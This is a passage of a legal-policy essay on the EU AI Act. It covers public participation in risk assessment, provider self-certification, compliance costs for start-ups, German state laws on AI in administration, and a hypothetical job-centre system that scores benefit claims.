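The binding articles mostly give people information and remedies once the system is finished. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system demand an explanation, and Article 85 lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to the authorities. These rights help a rejected applicant challenge a decision, but they come too late to influence the design.

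Ullstein and colleagues illustrate what participation can contribute with a machine translation project for African languages. More than 400 people without formal training, from at least 20 countries, helped produce translation data and benchmarks for over 30 languages, which the researchers could not have done alone. The project is good evidence that outsiders can supply missing knowledge, but it is less informative about a vendor's risk assessment, where participants may want the product changed or abandoned.

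Ullstein and colleagues also list well-known obstacles, including high costs, conflicting agendas and consultations that change nothing. The choice of participants can also reinforce existing inequalities of power. A duty only to consult would not prevent these problems, and a provider could satisfy it with one badly attended meeting. A token consultation would be harder to get away with if the provider also had to publish what participants said and explain why it rejected any of their input.

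### Who checks the provider?

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung raise the more basic objection that the Act leaves key tasks to the providers themselves. They describe the Act as the culmination of a "legal turn" in EU policy, away from self-regulation through non-binding ethics codes. If they are right, the Act still relies on some self-regulation.

The ranking software supports their objection, because its vendor decides which risks are foreseeable and acceptable and then certifies its own work. Participation would give the vendor better information, but the vendor would still make these decisions. Djeffal's remark about the TÜV makes outside checks sound more common than they are, since the Act doesn't require such a body to examine most Annex III systems.

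The Act's defenders can rightly reply that providers know their systems best and risk fines if an authority later finds a breach, but that risk depends on authorities having the staff and expertise to look. Sending every Annex III system to a notified body would also create problems. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) mentions capacity constraints at these bodies, and if Djeffal is right about the TÜV, technical inspectors would still miss some social effects. Outside checks for the systems that can do the most harm, with affected groups contributing evidence, would answer both criticisms better than either remedy alone.

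For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (FRA, 2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed AI developers, sellers and users in areas such as asylum, education and employment. The agency warns that the Act's broad definitions of AI systems and of high-risk AI could open loopholes, and calls practical guidance on implementation "much-needed". This matters because a provider that wrongly classifies its product as not high-risk avoids the whole process, including any participation in it. Interviews can show how organisations understand and approach such questions, but not how often their systems violate rights. The study was published two years before the duties for Annex III systems apply, so it cannot show how well those duties work.

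### The cost for start-ups

Djeffal accepted that regulation could slow start-ups down, since many lack the capacity to deal with legal questions soon after they are founded. But he argued that new and disruptive applications in particular should take legal, ethical and social aspects into account from the beginning. He suggested making legal advice part of start-up funding.

He also argued that a start-up that follows clear duties can limit its liability, and so enter fields that would otherwise be too risky. Marlies Temper, who leads data science programmes at the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria, was more pessimistic in the same debate. She and her colleagues expected compliance costs and fear of penalties, even unfounded fear, to become a serious obstacle, as they believed had happened with the GDPR. They also pointed out that uncertainty would last until courts decided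 the first cases.

Djeffal's point about liability is only partly right. The Act does not protect a compliant firm from claims for damages, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches relevant mandatory safety requirements. A start-up that complies avoids this presumption but can still be found liable.

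Regulatory sandboxes, which Djeffal also mentioned, offer firmer protection. A firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the Act for infringements in the sandbox, though it remains liable for damage to others. But Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, told IESE Insight that he was not sure the Act as a whole had found the right balance for smaller companies. He thought the legislature could have been bolder, for example by exempting some firms from certain rules until they reached a given size.

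Such an exemption would fit badly with Djeffal's view that start-ups should consider social effects from the start, because a hiring tool from a company of five can reject as many people as one from a large vendor. Legal advice would not cover the cost of participation either. A small vendor could still afford a few conversations with applicants and a disability organisation before finalising its design, and public funding could cover larger consultations where the possible harm justified them.

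## AI in public administration

In his 2023 chapter in Kohtamäki and Peuker's volume, Djeffal describes how the German state uses AI. He deliberately leaves the draft AI Act aside, so the comparisons with the Act below apply his criteria but are not his own. Djeffal returned to the subject with Richter in an eight-page report, *KI in der Verwaltung* (2024).

### What German authorities used AI for

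Djeffal took his overview from the federal government's answer to questions by members of parliament from Die Linke. The government listed 78 AI applications across the federal administration. Only about 10% aimed to automate a process completely, and far more assisted officials or automated part of their work. Most of the effort went into detecting various risks. A law covering only full automation would therefore have missed about 90% of these applications.

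The list dates from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a search found no more recent official total. The list also covered only the federal level. Germany's states do most of the country's administrative work, and Djeffal expected many more applications there.

Djeffal sorts AI by what it does in society, regardless of the technology or branch of government. The table gives one of his examples for each group and adds how the Act would probably treat it.

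| What the AI does | Djeffal's example | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates | Bobbi, a chatbot on Berlin's service portal | Must make clear that it is a machine; usually not high-risk |
| Recognises | Software that detects VAT fraud | Usually not high-risk, because a recital keeps the administrative work of tax authorities out of the entry on law enforcement |
| Knows | The Robert Koch Institute's tools for tracking infections | No matching entry in Annex III |
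| Acts | Road signs that a traffic control system changes automatically | High-risk if AI serves as a safety component in managing traffic |
| Recommends | SKALA, police software in North Rhine-Westphalia that forecasts burglaries by area | Probably not high-risk, because the entry on predicting crime concerns individual people |

Djeffal groups AI systems by what they do, without ranking their dangers. A chatbot that wrongly tells a caller she has no claim to a benefit can cost her a month's rent, though the Act mainly requires that callers be told they are dealing with a machine. SKALA's forecasts can influence where police patrol and therefore how often they stop the people who live there.

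### Schleswig-Holstein and the degree of automation

According to Djeffal, a law in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein is probably the country's most extensive attempt to regulate AI in administration. It has been in force since April 2022 and distinguishes between assistance, delegation and autonomous decisions. In principle, authorities may not use AI to exert direct force against people, to judge their personality or work performance, to identify crowds at public assemblies by biometric features, or to issue decisions that involve discretion. For other uses, the law sets requirements for transparency, human oversight, data governance, risk management and IT security. Anyone who objects to a delegated or autonomous decision can have a human decide instead.

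Djeffal objects that risk often depends on the area in which a system is used and its consequences there, as well as on the degree of automation. Some German authorities issue residents' parking permits fully automatically, and a mistake usually costs the resident a second application. By contrast, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model only to select childcare benefit claims for officials to review by hand. The model counted nationality as a risk factor, and the officials did not learn why it had picked a claim. The model was part of a scandal in which the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. On Schleswig-Holstein's scale of automation, it would probably have counted as assistance.

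The degree of automation still matters, because full automation removes the last person who might notice an error. Schleswig-Holstein also doesn't rely on the degree of automation alone, since most of its bans concern particular uses. Djeffal's objection is a good reason to add consequences to the scale, but not to abandon it.

He also noted that the law did not yet match the EU's approach. A government bill of March 2026, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2026), would rename the law the AI Deployment Act and declare that it supplements the AI Act, but would leave the levels of automation unchanged. Parliament referred the bill to committee on 19 March, according to its minutes (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2026). The bill also includes a compulsory digital citizen account, which was still only planned in September, according to ntv's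 *Digitales Bürgerkonto ab 2028* (2026).

A declaration may not be enough to reconcile Schleswig-Holstein's law with the AI Act. Under a recital of the Act, member states may not further restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. Schleswig-Holstein can argue that it is only regulating how its own authorities make decisions, but where its rules are stricter than the Act, a court may have to decide whether the Act permits them.

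### Bavaria and decisions that involve discretion

Bavaria chose a general clause in its Digital Act of July 2022. Authorities must regularly check whether fully automated procedures are still appropriate, objective and economical, and secure the use of AI with suitable measures of control and legal protection. Djeffal calls this approach more cautious and more design-oriented than Schleswig-Holstein's. The clause does not list the measures, so authorities can develop their own standards or borrow them from other rules, and the legislature does not have to amend the law for every new technology.

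However, a town hall that wants to buy an AI system cannot tell from the clause whether it needs test data, log files or a complaints procedure. Djeffal observes elsewhere in the chapter that spelling out constitutional requirements in ordinary statutes can help people comply, even if the requirements stay the same. By that reasoning, Schleswig-Holstein's longer list has an advantage that he does not acknowledge in his comparison.

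Federal law bars fully automated decisions that involve discretion, meaning those where the law leaves an authority a choice, such as whether to order the demolition of a shed built without a permit. Djeffal argues, however, that people already accept some automated discretion in practice. For example, traffic control systems change speed limits by themselves, and each new limit is legally an order to drivers.

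Djeffal's traffic example shows that automated discretion is sometimes acceptable, but it is weak evidence about decisions on individuals. Officials and engineers can settle in advance how dense traffic must be before the speed limit drops, and the limit then applies to every driver alike. A decision on whether someone may keep a shed is harder to settle in advance, because the owner may have reasons for keeping it that nobody foresaw.

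Bavaria has since gone much further than traffic signs. Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reported that on 2 December 2026 the state parliament passed a law allowing AI to make discretionary decisions, which previously only an official could make. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the law allows this in principle for all administrative procedures. Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, named grants, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a blank cheque that lacks limits and the transparency citizens need. Herrmann answered that officials make mistakes too, and that AI would give decisions a broader basis of knowledge.

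People can still challenge AI decisions in court, but this protects them only if judges can examine the reasons. A German court reviewing a discretionary decision checks whether the authority kept to the limits and purpose of its discretion. It can check little of this if nobody can reconstruct why the AI refused a building permit, for example. In 2023, Djeffal described Bavaria as more cautious than Schleswig-Holstein, but that no longer holds for discretionary decisions, which Schleswig-Holstein still reserves for people.

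### A duty to use AI

Djeffal gives two grounds for a duty to use AI. The UN disability convention is the clearer one because he reads it as binding public authorities directly. An authority could help fulfil this duty by offering a form that people can complete by speaking, a use he mentions in his survey. The duty would not cover software that searches the same form for signs of fraud, because such software does not help disabled applicants.

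His other ground, the right to good administration in the EU Charter, applies more widely because it covers administrative decisions of every kind. He bases the duty on the right to fair and timely decisions, but the same article also gives people the right to a hearing before an adverse decision, access to their file and a statement of reasons. A system that cut the wait from three months to three days but could not give reasons would make decisions more timely while undermining another right in the article.

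Djeffal's tax example shows how the need for speed can lead authorities to automate before legal protections are in place. German tax offices had too many cases and struggled to treat them consistently, so they introduced automated systems. The legislature regulated those systems only afterwards.

Djeffal ends the chapter by distinguishing technology that is merely compatible with the constitution from technology that helps realise its aims. He cites the jurist Fritz Werner, who described administrative law as constitutional law made concrete. For Djeffal, administrative law connects constitutional ideals with everyday practice, so it can steer the design of technology towards those ideals. He found that German administrative law had so far responded to AI mainly by trying to reduce risks. A more ambitious approach would require lawyers to rethink parts of the field.

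### Public bodies in Annex III

Many of the uses listed in Annex III are state functions. They include deciding on essential benefits, prioritising emergency calls, assessing evidence or a person's risk of offending, examining asylum and visa applications, and helping courts interpret facts and law. Other entries, such as those on education and recruitment, apply to both public and private bodies.

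The Act's list of high-risk uses largely meets Djeffal's objection to Schleswig-Holstein's law, because it starts from how AI is used. In July 2026 the German cabinet backed a bill that would let authorities use AI in asylum and visa procedures, according to Abendzeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026). Under the Act, a tool that evaluates an asylum seeker's account will generally be high-risk even if an official makes the decision. This is sensible because a mistake could send someone back to persecution.

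Annex III falls short of Djeffal's criteria in some areas covered by Bavaria's plans. It does not list building permits, market pitches or business grants, so AI could exercise discretion over them without triggering the Act's high-risk duties. A trader who loses her pitch at the weekly market may lose most of her income, and she would have to rely on data protection law, Bavaria's general clause and the courts for protection.

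### A claim for basic income support

Suppose a German job centre buys software to assess claims for basic income support, which goes to people who cannot cover their living costs. The software reads payslips and rental contracts, calculates the payment and scores each claim for likely errors. It approves claims with low scores and passes the rest to an official. One claimant, a cleaner, has three employers and irregular hours. Her payslips differ every month, so she gets a high score and waits six weeks.

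The system is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The system also profiles claimants, which rules out an exemption. The vendor should discover through its risk management, before launch, that people with irregular earnings receive high scores more often.

As the deployer, the job centre must assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to overrule the software. It must monitor the software, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, register its use of the software in an EU database and tell claimants about it. It must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These duties apply from December 2027, or from August 2030 if the software was already on the market and its design has not changed.

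The Act does not require a person to make every decision, so the software may approve claims by itself. German social procedure law allows this if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. That helps the cleaner if the form has space for her to explain her hours. Her right to an explanation under Article 86 may not help during the six weeks, because it depends on a decision that significantly affects her, and being placed in a slower queue may not count as one.

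Djeffal's criteria would add a design goal. The Act requires appropriate accuracy, which a provider measures against the system's intended purpose. Software meant to find overpayments can therefore be very accurate and still miss underpayments. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has derived a right to the means for a dignified existence from the constitution. Software that treats claimants equally and gives reasons might be compatible with that right. To help realise it, the software would also have to flag underpayments and tell claimants about allowances they have not claimed.

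AI could even find people who never applied for benefits. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), Austria's National Council approved a law in September 2026 that creates a basis for fully automated decisions and for benefits without an application. One model is the family allowance, which parents already receive without applying. To pay income support this way, authorities would have to combine data on people's earnings, families and homes. That would put the right to a dignified existence in tension with data protection, and Djeffal's idea of realising the constitution does not settle how to balance the two.

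A duty to use AI could also weaken the cleaner's protection. An impact assessment is worth doing only if the job centre can still decide against the software. Managers who believe the law requires AI will be tempted to treat the assessment as paperwork, and officials who often overrule the scores may seem to be obstructing the law's aim. Herrmann's point about human error supports Djeffal here, because claimants also suffer when their files go unread for months. But it justifies the software only if the job centre has compared the software's errors and delays with those of the officials.

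Djeffal's condition that AI must promote fair and timely decisions offers only limited protection, because the authority would judge for itself whether the condition was met, and a tight budget would give it a reason to be lenient. A safer rule would require the job centre to decide claims correctly within a fixed period, and would let it choose AI only after comparing it with other methods, such as hiring more staff, in a trial. If the trial measured wrongful suspicion and underpayment as well as average speed, the cleaner's six-week wait would count against the software.
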